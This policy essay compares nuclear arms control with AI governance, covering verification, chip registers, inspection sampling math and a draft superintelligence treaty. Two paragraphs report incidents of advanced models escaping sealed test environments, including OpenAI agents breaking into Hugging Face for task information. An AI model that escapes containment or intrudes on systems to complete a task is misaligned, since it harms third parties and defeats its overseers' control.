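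In 1963, President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 states could have nuclear weapons within a decade. Only nine have them today. Panda and LaRoche describe a more mixed history than admirers of the NPT and the IAEA, who credit those institutions for the low number. In their account, some countries yielded to American pressure or gave up over cost, and Israeli air strikes destroyed the programs in Iraq and Syria. Argentina and Brazil changed course after they became democracies and turned to regional cooperation. South Africa built six warheads and then dismantled them as apartheid was ending. China and France didn't join the NPT until 1992.

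They equally doubt that careful diplomacy explains 81 years without nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American planners prepared an invasion without knowing the extent of the Soviet nuclear presence on the island. A Soviet submarine nearly used a nuclear torpedo against the US Navy. When an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, American fighters carrying nuclear weapons took off to escort it home. Digi24's *Norocul se poate epuiza* ("Luck can run out"), a Romanian news account of the essay, took its headline from this part of the argument.

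Panda and LaRoche may separate institutions from pressure too sharply. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 while the United States was pressing it to stop its weapons program, so the treaty gave Washington a specific commitment to demand. A powerful state can also use inspections to learn whom to press. Still, their history matters for AI because it changes what would follow if AI turned out to resemble nuclear technology. On Afina and Lewis's account, the nuclear model would then work if AI had a good equivalent of plutonium, whereas Panda and LaRoche's account implies that AI governance could copy the nuclear system closely and still fail against a determined state.

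Panda and LaRoche also take up Stewart's question of whether governments agree on the danger. According to Minval, recent disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that advanced models had left their test environments and gained unauthorized internet access caused alarm in Washington. Panda and LaRoche doubt that such incidents can sustain political pressure for long-term oversight, because they remain far from most people's lives and haven't yet caused large-scale damage. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki made the nuclear danger undeniable, and AI has had no comparable event. They add that waiting for one would be too dangerous.

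In the October podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and should come first. They think the same was true of nuclear weapons. Their priorities are the opposite of what one would expect if nuclear-trained experts had pushed AI governance toward treaties between states.

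Rebecca Gibbons, a political scientist who has written a book on American leadership of the nonproliferation system, also ends up at domestic regulation. Writing in War on the Rocks in September 2026, she leaves treaties largely aside and compares who makes the dangerous decisions. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone. The heads of frontier developers can release a model that other people may later use to do great harm. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers may refuse an illegal order. Company executives have no democratic mandate and answer to investors. (Impeachment takes weeks and a launch takes minutes, so that particular check helps only if Congress acts beforehand.)

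Gibbons's second comparison is about "surety", the Pentagon's term for keeping weapons safe, secure and under positive control. Nuclear-armed states guard their weapons closely, while AI companies make money by distributing their products widely. Her example is the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents got onto the internet from a test environment that was supposed to be sealed, then broke into Hugging Face to get information for their assigned task. Gibbons wants stricter security for such tests, perhaps delays in releasing more capable models, and tight limits on systems that improve themselves. She also wants oversight of every organization involved, because she doesn't trust corporate goodwill.

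Gibbons rejects the "Manhattan Project" language of racing, but she still uses the nuclear comparison when she asks why companies shouldn't have to meet a standard like the one for custody of a warhead. That standard makes sense only if advanced models are as dangerous as nuclear weapons, which Afina and Lewis did not accept. A reader who thinks the danger is smaller could still agree with her about executives who answer only to investors.

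### Keeping some of the parts

A 2025 RAND study by Benjamin Boudreaux, Edward Geist and two colleagues examines the conditions that made agreement possible in nuclear history. According to Hatz's summary, the study starts with the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The researchers conclude that rivals won't regard an AI agreement as fair if it makes one country's lead permanent.

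The NPT seems to contradict this, since most countries signed it despite its unequal terms. The researchers explain that by the 1960s the two superpowers could each destroy the other and shared an interest in stopping other countries from joining them. They expect no similar basis for a broad AI agreement until the major powers share an idea of "AI stability" and see a benefit in joint restraint.

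This is close to what Stewart wrote in 2023, and it creates a problem for any scheme that would reserve powerful chips for countries that already lead. China would have good reason to see such a scheme as another Baruch Plan. But "AI stability" is a vague goal. Governments in the 1960s could at least estimate how many missiles the other side had, but it's much less obvious how governments today would know that two AI programs had reached a stable balance. Geist is the one author with a clear nuclear background, so the study is only partly evidence of what nuclear-trained people recommend.

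An earlier RAND report, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), recommends different governance for different kinds of AI. It suggests that an international structure like the nuclear one may suit AI that could do serious, widespread harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and relies on physical assets that someone can monitor. If the AI is dangerous but easy to get, the rules for genetic engineering may be a better guide. AI that poses little risk may need no more than the sort of governance the internet has. Michael Vermeer is a physical scientist who works on many technologies, so he isn't counted here as a nuclear-trained expert. But his conditions explain how sensible people can disagree about "AI" when they are picturing different things, such as a giant training run that needs substantial resources and buildings, or an open-weight model that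 runs on a laptop without either.

Panda and his co-author James McKeon gave the most practical advice, in the same month that Panda's *Foreign Affairs* essay criticized the analogy. They think nuclear experience does help with verification. Governments need a way to know whether domestic firms and foreign competitors are keeping their promises, and nuclear experts have spent decades on that problem.

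Nuclear-trained experts warn first against planning for the worst case. American planners never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike, and uncertainty about what a rival can do is harmful. A sensible verification system reduces that uncertainty to a level that governments can accept. If AI researchers insist on a system that no imaginable cheating could defeat, they may never have anything to offer negotiators. This advice is risky because some AI failures might happen too fast for a merely good system to catch.

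Panda and McKeon also urge people in AI to take definitions and mechanics seriously, however tedious they are. New START's rule for counting bombers is a good example. An AI agreement would need equally tedious rules for what counts as a training run, or when several small data centers count as one.

Panda and McKeon want the technical work to start now, even if a political opening looks unlikely. They illustrate their post with a photograph from the Joint Verification Experiments of 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The two governments had signed a treaty limiting the size of underground tests in 1974, but it didn't take effect until 1990, after they had agreed on how to verify it. The experiments helped negotiators reach that agreement. Panda and McKeon recommend assembling technical advisers for similar work, and they propose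 an expert exchange on verification.

This lays groundwork for agreements between states, which gives some support to the claim that nuclear-trained experts pushed AI governance toward treaties. But Panda and McKeon don't suggest to AI researchers that a treaty is within reach. They say that domestic and international politics have been the main obstacle to nuclear verification, and that ambitious technical proposals for AI will face the same obstacle.

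Arms control specialists don't always use "arms control" to mean a deal between governments. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, a July 2026 feature in the Arms Control Association's magazine, presents an initiative in which governments, AI firms and security experts would work together from the beginning to shape the technology before today's choices limit later ones. Counting every use of "arms control" as support for treaties between states would therefore overstate that support.

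### Arms control between Washington and Beijing

The clearest evidence that nuclear-trained experts pushed AI governance toward treaties between states is Kissinger and Allison's *The Path to AI Arms Control*, which *Foreign Affairs* published in October 2023. As national security adviser, Kissinger helped negotiate the first agreements limiting American and Soviet strategic arms. Allison wrote a classic study of the Cuban missile crisis and worked at the Pentagon in the 1990s. They wanted the American and Chinese leaders to begin talks on AI while only those two countries were AI superpowers. In the longer run, they wanted formal negotiations among the leading AI nations and an international agency comparable to the IAEA.

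Two experts in nuclear strategy wrote this plan, which centers on states. But they also said that private companies were developing AI, whereas governments had developed nuclear weapons, and that software was easy to copy. They thought a global body with authority over AI would fail for the same reason that early plans for international control of atomic energy had failed, because great powers wouldn't give up their sovereignty. Although this plan best fits the claim that nuclear-trained experts pushed for treaties, it starts with national efforts to prevent the worst outcomes and informal talks among experts, and only then moves toward a wider agreement.

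Like Geist and Roberts, other nuclear-trained people have leaned toward agreements between states, though usually for weapons. Wilfred Wan, who directs research on weapons of mass destruction at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, led the paper *Trust but Quantify*. He and his colleagues call verification the operational backbone of any arms control regime, and they want a way to measure the strength of verification that could inform AI governance. Their paper measures how closely states have checked each other in the past. This helps people design agreements, but it isn't a recommendation that states sign an AI treaty.

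Some arms control scholars have joined the debate without becoming advocates. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) brought together two arms control scholars, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and several specialists in international conflict. Vaynman's earlier work with Andrew Coe gives little reason for optimism. In a 2020 article, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, they argued that monitoring must reveal enough to prove that a state is complying without endangering that state's security, and that often no level of monitoring does both. For example, an inspector who learns enough about a data center to confirm what it is training might also learn how to copy or sabotage the work.

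People outside the nuclear profession can give more confident accounts of nuclear history. In an interview about AI treaties, the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns on the harms of technology, said that nonproliferation happened largely because of technology. On this view, adversaries couldn't trust each other's promises until someone built tools to check them, and the urgent task for AI is to build equivalent tools. Panda and McKeon also support building these tools, but they think politics held back nuclear verification more than technology did. If they are right, governments could leave a working chip monitor unused for years while they argue about who gets to install it.

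### Two officials and one sentence

Officials sometimes get to put their recommendations into practice. Pranay Vaddi was the senior director for arms control, disarmament and nonproliferation at the National Security Council, which advises the president. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he and Chris McGuire, the former State Department arms control expert, describe how a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons became part of American policy and then of diplomacy with China.

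The idea of restricting AI's role in decisions to use nuclear weapons didn't start with nuclear-trained experts. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended in 2021 that governments do this. McGuire, then at the White House, suggested in mid-2021 that the United States make such a commitment. He recalls that Defense Department officials found the suggestion odd because they couldn't see why anyone would let AI make the decision. He thinks the commitment got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's main statement of nuclear policy, almost because officials had more important things to argue about.

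The sentence is a promise to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. McGuire stresses that this does not ban AI throughout nuclear command and control. He wants the limit to apply to the decision to launch, and expects AI to be very useful in other areas, such as early warning. Britain and France adopted versions of the promise later in 2022.

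Vaddi says in the ChinaTalk interview that the United States then worked for a couple of years to get a similar statement from China. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was simpler and narrower than the American policy. Vaddi counts it as a win when the same sentence appears in both governments' accounts of a meeting, but he wouldn't call it an agreement.

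Others with government experience describe the statement more generously. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, calls it an agreement in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) and sees a growing international consensus behind it. Christopher Ford, who ran the State Department's nonproliferation bureau during the first Trump administration, also writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026) that the two leaders agreed. Vaddi's description is safer, because the statement contains no procedure for checking whether either side keeps its word.

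Verifying an agreement would be hard because, as Vaddi points out, outsiders would have to understand how each country is building AI into its military, which both countries keep secret. In a 2025 article for the *Texas National Security Review*, Herbert Lin, who studies cyber and nuclear security at Stanford, says this makes states unlikely to agree to limit AI in nuclear weapons. He thinks verification would be daunting even with highly intrusive inspections. He says each country can instead reduce the risks from its own use of AI, and suggests starting with uses where the stakes are low and people have time to review the results.

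The Biden-Xi statement is therefore evidence that nuclear-trained officials brought an AI issue into talks between states. It is weak evidence that they pushed AI governance as a whole toward treaties, because the recommendation came from an AI commission, the subject was nuclear weapons, and the result was a shared sentence without inspections or a treaty.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) reported on a meeting where experts discussed what AI governance could learn from the nuclear age. Panda and Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, each wrote a background paper for it. The participants saw significant scope for policies to reduce the risks of using AI in nuclear command, control and communications. Nuclear experts' knowledge of how launch orders are transmitted is useful for such policies, but it is less obviously relevant to how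 a company should test a chatbot.

McGuire, whose career connects nuclear arms control to AI more directly than almost anyone's, later moved to chip policy. Export controls on chips act through states, but one government can impose them on China through domestic law, without a treaty or China's consent.

### Lost confidence in nuclear treaties

Perry World House's 2026 paper on emerging technology casts doubt on whether the Cold War's treaty-based approach can still work even for nuclear weapons, which would make this an awkward time for nuclear experts to propose it for AI. A successor to New START would have to deal with China as well as Russia, and China is building up its forces while Washington and Beijing remain divided over several political disputes. Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about having enough weapons to face China also helped prevent New START's extension. Domestic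 politics could stop a new treaty from being ratified or carried out.

Events in 2026 offered little encouragement. China tested a missile over the Pacific in July, and France announced plans to enlarge its arsenal. American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to negotiate away its program had not succeeded. The Iranian case also weakens a 2023 example from Afina and Lewis, who credited the IAEA with helping to prevent proliferation "thus far" in Iran.

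Perry World House still sees promise in cooperation that covers both AI and nuclear weapons. International concern about AI has created some diplomatic momentum, and the paper proposes using it to reduce nuclear risks by means other than traditional arms control. This differs from the charge that nuclear experts use their prestige to pull AI toward treaties, because these experts hope that attention to AI will help revive stalled nuclear diplomacy.

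The paper also answers two common objections to agreements about military AI. The first is that the technology changes too quickly. The paper responds that armed forces take years to absorb a new capability, so an agreement wouldn't become obsolete right away. The second is that the involvement of private companies complicates any agreement. The paper responds that commercial standards and testing methods are already partly public, which makes them easier to write into an agreement than the details of a secret weapons program. Both responses are plausible for military systems but weaker for a commercial model that millions of people can use on the day a company releases it.

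### Does published opinion represent the profession?

Experts with careers in nuclear policy don't share one view of AI. Stewart, who works on nonproliferation, doubted that an IAEA for AI was timely, while Kissinger and Allison wanted something like it eventually. Panda criticizes the nuclear analogy but still thinks AI researchers should learn from nuclear verification. Even the experts who disagree most about treaties often agree that governments need a shared view of the danger before a treaty can succeed. They draw this lesson from their nuclear training, and it tends to slow the push toward treaties.

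A dozen or so authors can't show whether most nuclear experts oppose AI treaties, because the profession includes inspectors, weapons designers, military planners and diplomats in many countries. Nearly everyone discussed here works in the United States or Europe and publishes in English. A Chinese or Russian arms control official might put much more or much less weight on agreements between governments.

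Sceptics are also easier to find, which could make the profession look more sceptical than it is. Altman's call for an agency gave them a well-known proposal to criticize, and editors like experts who say that a popular comparison is wrong. An engineer who believes in AI treaties may spend years designing a seal for a server rack and publish the results without mentioning treaties in the title. Officials who favor negotiations may not be free to publish.

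The nuclear experts who write about AI have also chosen to take an interest in it, which many of their colleagues did not. In the ChinaTalk interview, Vaddi recalls that when AI came up, people working on nuclear weapons usually wondered why they needed to talk about that as well, when they already had delayed modernization programs, Russian threats and a growing Chinese arsenal to worry about.

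## How would chip accounting between states work?

Even nuclear experts who doubt that AI needs an agency like the IAEA tend to think their field offers useful lessons on checking whether states keep their promises. The most developed attempt to apply those lessons is chip accounting, in which states would let inspectors check their records of AI chips and of what runs on them.

The proposals measure computation in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation. Developers measure a training run, the long computation that sets a model's parameters, by the number of FLOP it takes. A treaty can then set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which some duty applies.

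### Why chips

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and compute. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern, and they give four reasons.

Compute is detectable because large training runs need large buildings and a lot of electricity. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, the chip that many of these proposals use as a yardstick, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep other people from using it. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed.

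Officials can also quantify compute by counting chips and multiplying by their speed, whereas nobody has a good way to count talent. Finally, few companies can make the chips. Even TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that dominates production, depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing such data center chips. These market shares date from 2020 to 2023, and Sastry and colleagues warn that they could change.

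A satellite can photograph a data center but can't show what its computers are doing, and most large data centers hold ordinary machines. An owner could also put a data center underground. Still, the case for watching training is fairly strong, because a finished model needs far fewer chips to run than it took to train. Regulators therefore have their best chance to detect a model during training, before copies circulate.

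A few months before this paper came out, Kissinger and Allison, both veterans of nuclear strategy, wrote that inspectors could count nuclear weapons because they were physical objects, while the essence of AI was "conceptual". Sastry and colleagues quoted the passage in a footnote to their own argument that chips might make strong agreements workable. So the two strategists thought AI gave inspectors little to count, and the people who pointed to chips came mostly from AI companies and AI research centers. This counts against the view that nuclear-trained experts caused the focus on countable assets.

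### Declaring the chips

Two papers from the spring of 2023 examined how inspections might work. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023), a computer scientist at Harvard, designed a way to check what chips had been used for. (Chinchilla is an AI model.) In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Mauricio Baker of Stanford searched the history of nuclear inspections for methods to adapt. Baker did most of that research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team. In 2025 he and four colleagues extended this work in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper.

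The first step copies IAEA safeguards almost directly. Each state would tell an international body the locations, capabilities and identification numbers of its AI chips. Baker would also have states declare the machines that make the chips. He would allow the chips only in factories, data centers, storage sites and disposal sites, or briefly in transit between them. This would make inspection simpler, because a large stock of chips anywhere else would break the rules, whatever the chips were doing.

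Shavit would start the register at the factory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient AI training. Each chip would get an ID there, and the register would record who held it through packaging and shipping to its final owner. If a batch went missing, the last recorded holder would be held responsible.

Governments might refuse to say where their data centers are. But nearly all states have told the IAEA where their nuclear energy plants are, and Baker points out that Washington and Moscow even gave each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. A list of data center locations is also much less sensitive than a record of what a company runs inside them.

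### Confirming the inventory

Inspectors would then pick identification numbers at random from the register and ask the operator to produce those chips. The operator might say that a missing chip had just been shipped, so Baker would require data centers to hold every chip for a minimum period before shipping it, which he compares to an IAEA practice. Inspectors would watch the exits so that nobody could move chips from room to room ahead of them. They would also compare the building with its declared floor plan, as IAEA inspectors do, to find hidden rooms.

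Inspectors could monitor the gates of chip factories around the clock, as Americans did outside a Russian missile factory under the INF Treaty. Instruments on the production machines could show whether a factory was making more chips than it reported. Inspectors would watch operators destroy retired chips, or the treaty could require operators to store them until they were obsolete.

Baker counts at least five layers of defense against hoarding chips at undeclared sites and three against tampering with declared ones. He offers the scheme to show that nuclear methods can be adapted, without recommending that states adopt it. His confidence comes from the nuclear record, in which the strongest version of each kind of verification (for nonproliferation, for American and Soviet or Russian arms limits, and for test bans) has had no known major failure. That record would not include any cheating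 that went undetected.

### Logging the work

Nuclear practice gives less help with the next step, which is finding out what the chips are used for. Inspectors worry about plutonium itself, so they learn most of what they need from its location. A chip could be modelling the climate or training a system to break into computers, and an inspector couldn't tell which from even a perfect inventory.

Shavit proposes that the chips keep a log:

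1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip and copies the piece of the AI model then in its memory. The timing has to be random, or the operator could swap in an innocent model just beforehand.
2. The firmware turns the copy into a hash, a short fingerprint that practically no other data would match. It stores the hash where the operator can't change it, and the operator keeps the copy.
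3. The developer saves a "training transcript" containing the training data in order, the settings and some intermediate versions of the model.
4. When an inspector finds a hash, the developer must supply the transcript that explains it. The inspector reruns a few short stretches of the training and checks whether the results come out nearly the same. Small hardware errors mean that they won't match exactly.
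5. The rerun takes place on a "trusted cluster", an isolated set of computers that both sides have checked. The inspector learns whether the run broke a rule and doesn't see the model or its data.

Arms control inspectors have dealt with a milder version of the secrecy problem than AI inspectors would, because a careless AI inspection could give away the product itself. Under New START, the host opened the front end of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without learning their design.

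The fourth step doesn't work reliably yet. It builds on proof-of-learning, a technique that lets developers show that they trained a model, and researchers have already found ways to fool it. Treaty inspectors would face a harder version of this problem, because the cheater knows exactly how the real training went and a government might be willing to spend twice the cost of the run on faking the records. Shavit leaves the solution to future research.

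He also admits that there is no simple way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, so at first some chips would have to be exempt from logging. This would leave a large gap in an agreement between rivals, because the system could show only that no forbidden training took place on the chips a state had agreed to monitor.

Baker and his RAND colleagues respond to such weaknesses by adding independent methods. They describe six layers:

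- security features inside the chips, including logs like Shavit's
- devices that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like electricity use
- programs for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

The sensors come closest to nuclear material accounting. If an operator reports a small training run but the data center uses enough power for a large one, the operator would have to explain the discrepancy.

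A cheater needs to beat the system only at its weakest point, so the RAND team splits verification into four questions that inspectors must answer separately: whether the declared work happened as described, whether it followed the rules, whether the known data centers did any other large jobs, and whether there are undeclared data centers. Reliable answers to three of these do little to rule out cheating if the fourth is a guess.

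### Inspecting a sample

Inspectors can't open every server, so they would check a sample. Suppose a state wants to finish a secret training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Each of its chips can do 10^15 FLOP a second, roughly the speed of an H100, and 40 percent of that capacity goes to useful work.

Work per chip: 10^15 × 0.4 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP

Chips needed: 10^26 ÷ (3.1 × 10^21) ≈ 32,000

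If the state has declared a million chips, about 3.2 percent of them are working on the secret run. The chance that a random sample of 100 chips includes none of these is (1 − 0.032)^100, or about 4 percent, so the chance that it includes at least one is about 96 percent.

That is a small inspection for a million chips, but it depends on two big assumptions. One is that every chip is on the register. If the state used 32,000 undeclared chips, inspectors could examine all one million registered chips and find nothing wrong.

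The other assumption is that inspecting a misused chip reveals the misuse. If that happened only half the time, the probability of detection would fall to about 80 percent. Shavit's formula accounts for part of this problem by allowing for chips that logged nothing. But a log recorded before a run passes the legal limit also looks innocent, so he promises only to catch runs of at least twice the limit and suggests setting the limit lower to compensate.

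With a limit of 5 × 10^25 FLOP in this example, only logs from the last 45 days would be incriminating. If each chip saved a log every ten days on average, as Shavit assumes, the probability would still be about 96 percent. If it saved one every 90 days, the probability would drop to 72 percent. More frequent logs would help inspectors, but saving a log briefly stops the chip and may hold up thousands of others working on the same model.

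If the state spread the run over a full year to avoid detection, it would need only about 8,000 chips, and one sample of 100 would have only a 55 percent chance of including one of them. Inspectors could bring the chance back to 96 percent by taking a new sample every quarter. Small runs are harder to detect. A run of 10^24 FLOP over 90 days would take about 320 chips, and inspectors would need a sample of around 10,000 to have the same 96 percent chance of finding one.

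Shavit estimated how many inspectors a worldwide system would need. He assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and wanted a 90 percent chance of detecting a training run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. That would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, the system would need about 232 inspectors, compared with the IAEA's 280 in 2021.

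The comparison is encouraging but uncertain, because it assumes that each inspector can check a thousand chips a year, or about four every working day. For each chip, the inspector has to confirm the serial number, read the log and look for signs of tampering. If inspectors managed only one a day, the agency would need about four times as many, or over 900 people. Shavit's estimate also has to treat the world's chips as one pool, because a government could otherwise split a training run among several companies so that each used only a tiny share of its chips.

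Baker compared costs in a different way and concluded that chip inspections would cost less than the IAEA's inspections or roughly the same, by which he meant less than ten times as much.

### Investigating discrepancies

If an inspector asks to see a chip and it is missing, it may have burned out and been thrown away. A good system must let inspectors find out what happened without treating every clerical error as a breach of the treaty.

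The RAND team suggests a series of escalating responses. The inspecting side would first ask for clarification and then investigate the site. If doubts remained, it could demand more intrusive checks there, ask the operator to pause some computers, or impose partial penalties. Nuclear inspectors have a similar practice called a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspicious site outside the normal schedule. The RAND team also borrows the rule that refusing to cooperate counts as evidence of a violation.

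The system would also need a threshold for unexplained computing, like the IAEA's significant quantities for plutonium and uranium. In the example above, one percent of the work of a million chips over 90 days is about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A one percent error in the power meters could therefore hide a very large training run, which is why the other layers matter.

Blame is harder to assign than at a nuclear plant, because many AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies. A forbidden run might be the work of the customer, the cloud company or the government behind them. The RAND team would treat whether the host government reported the run as a clue to who was responsible. That government should be able to spot trouble on its territory before foreign inspectors do, so its silence would make it a suspect.

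Baker takes his main lesson about investigations from Iraq, which ran a secret weapons program in buildings next to sites the IAEA was inspecting. Inspectors had little authority to look beyond what Iraq declared. After 1991, states expanded the agency's powers, but changes that needed each country's ratification took years longer than those the agency could make under existing agreements. He concludes that an AI agreement should start small and give inspectors powers that can grow. Nuclear inspections developed the same way. The IAEA began with research reactors, and Washington and Moscow allowed inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

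### A complete draft

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a possible treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, which began turning from technical safety research toward policy in 2023 (*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, 2025). *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already included a draft treaty and noted that there were few others.

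MIRI's draft is much stricter than a system for inspecting big training runs. It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental tasks, possibly for decades. It sets these limits:

- Training runs above 10^24 FLOP are illegal.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Smaller runs need no permission.
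- Further training of a model that already exists may not exceed 10^23 FLOP.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues described as near the frontier in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The draft would have made that training illegal.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, work together or have a fast enough connection. Panda and McKeon told AI researchers to take tedious definitions like this one seriously. The 16-chip threshold makes sense for the upper limit of 10^24 FLOP, because 16 H100s at 40 percent utilization would need about five years to reach it. But they would reach 10^22 FLOP in less than three weeks, so people with small unmonitored clusters could easily do runs that legally require approval.

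A training run of 10^24 FLOP needs so few chips that sampling alone couldn't enforce such low thresholds. So the draft would at first give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, to check whether they were training new models or only running existing ones. Meanwhile, engineers would try to build tamper-resistant monitors into the chips to reduce the number of visits needed.

Each state would have to ban forbidden work within its borders, including by companies. It would also have to restrict research that leads toward superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, since better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Scher and colleagues dislike this requirement and say restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblower programs and intelligence gathering, because only thousands or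 tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. A technical body under the Council would track chips and propose rule changes. Its director could tighten thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

Article III lets the Council approve a challenge inspection only if all its members agree. As worded, this seems to let the United States or China block an inspection of its own facilities. That is a strange power to give the two countries most capable of cheating, even though both would keep their spy agencies and satellites and the draft protects their right to verify independently.

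Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions. States outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. If anyone still tried to build superintelligence, members could use other means to disrupt the project.

The draft closely fits the critics' description of nuclear-style AI governance. Under it, states check each other, inspectors count assets, and a threat backs the rules. Its preamble follows the NPT's. But the draft comes from an institute with roots in AI safety. It is severe because of a belief that superintelligence could kill everyone, and it borrows from the NPT to give that belief a legal form.

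Scher and colleagues write that earlier treaties show that states can accept similar arrangements, but don't show that the arrangements would work for AI. They also say that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist, and propose reaching it in stages that begin with openness and confidence-building.

### How much of it works today

The table sorts the main tools by how developed they are. It relies mostly on the RAND team's July 2025 assessment, so newer tests may have advanced some of the tools.

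| Task | In use | Prototype or pilot | Only on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | Serial numbers, export-control checks on buyers | | A world register that follows each chip until disposal |
| Confirming inventories | Sampling, seals and cameras at nuclear sites | | The same system for AI data centers |
| Logging work | Security features on some AI chips | Software that certifies how a model was made | Logs that a hostile state can't fake or delete |
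| Checking training records | | Proof-of-learning, which researchers have fooled | A reliable test of full training transcripts |
| Testing a secret model | | A British pilot with Anthropic | Tests between rival governments |
| Monitoring from outside the chip | | | Recorders and sensors that both sides trust |
| Learning from people | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | | Special programs for an AI treaty |

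The most relevant test is the British pilot, in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, worked with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, to run safety tests confidentially. The pilot used Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that lets two parties combine secret data in an agreed program and see only the result. The parties wanted the pilot to succeed, but a treaty would need the same method to withstand a government trying to break it.

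Current chips probably wouldn't withstand that. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 across its own and AMD's versions of this kind of technology. Many hardware flaws can't be repaired after manufacture, and the RAND team calculates that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Attaching devices to existing chips may be a cheaper way to start, but somebody still has to build the devices and let hostile experts try to defeat them.

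The parts of chip accounting that rely on people and paperwork could begin soon. A state could declare its data centers next month if it wanted to, and inspectors could count the chips. Researchers are still working out how to prove to a rival intelligence service what those chips had computed.

Fujimoto and Benz observe that nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. No comparable test shows whether an AI system will do harm. Even with better inspection, an inspector might prove that a training run stayed below 10^24 FLOP without knowing whether the resulting model was safe. The RAND team accepts this and treats choosing good rules as a separate job.

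### Where the parts came from

Much of the inventory side of the scheme comes from nuclear practice, including the declarations, gate monitoring and challenge inspections. The hashes, signed firmware and protected hardware come from computer security, and the method of rerunning short stretches of training comes from machine learning research. Most of the unsolved problems are in these newer parts, where nuclear experience can suggest what a satisfactory check would look like but can't provide one.

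Even the inventory side has precedents outside nuclear arms control. Shavit describes the chip register as an extension of the tracking that companies already do to comply with export controls, and compares refusing to cooperate to refusing to cooperate with a financial audit. Accountants were sampling records long before the IAEA existed. Someone who knew nothing about nuclear weapons could probably have come up with a register and random checks.

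Nuclear experts' experience with governments inspecting each other's secret sites would be their hardest contribution to replace. Negotiators had to settle who escorts an inspector, who examines the inspector's equipment, and what the host may keep covered. Commercial auditing offers less of this experience because companies seldom have to worry that an auditor will use the visit to choose military targets.

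## Can chips be controlled the way nuclear material is?

Critics say chip accounting misses the spread of AI, because an inventory of chips doesn't record copied models or cheaper training. Sastry and colleagues, who argued for controlling chips, had already conceded much of this. An appendix to their 2024 paper compares computing power to uranium and explains where the comparison fails.

Miners dig up uranium ore, and mills turn it into a powder called yellowcake. Enrichment plants then raise the share of uranium-235, a little for reactor fuel and much further for a bomb. In AI, factories make chips from raw materials, and developers use the chips to train models, some of which may be capable enough to be dangerous. Both processes are long, difficult and expensive, and outsiders can watch several of the steps. Chips look easier to control in one respect, because some steps in making advanced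 chips depend on a single company, while each of the dual-use goods monitored by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Sastry and colleagues note in a footnote that a chip is, strictly speaking, more like a centrifuge, the spinning machine that enriches uranium, than like uranium itself. The distinction matters for inspections. Inspectors can count a plant's centrifuges to learn how fast it could enrich uranium, then measure the uranium it produces. They could likewise count a data center's chips to learn how fast it could train a model, but the resulting model is a file that anyone with access can copy.

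### Chips that nobody declared

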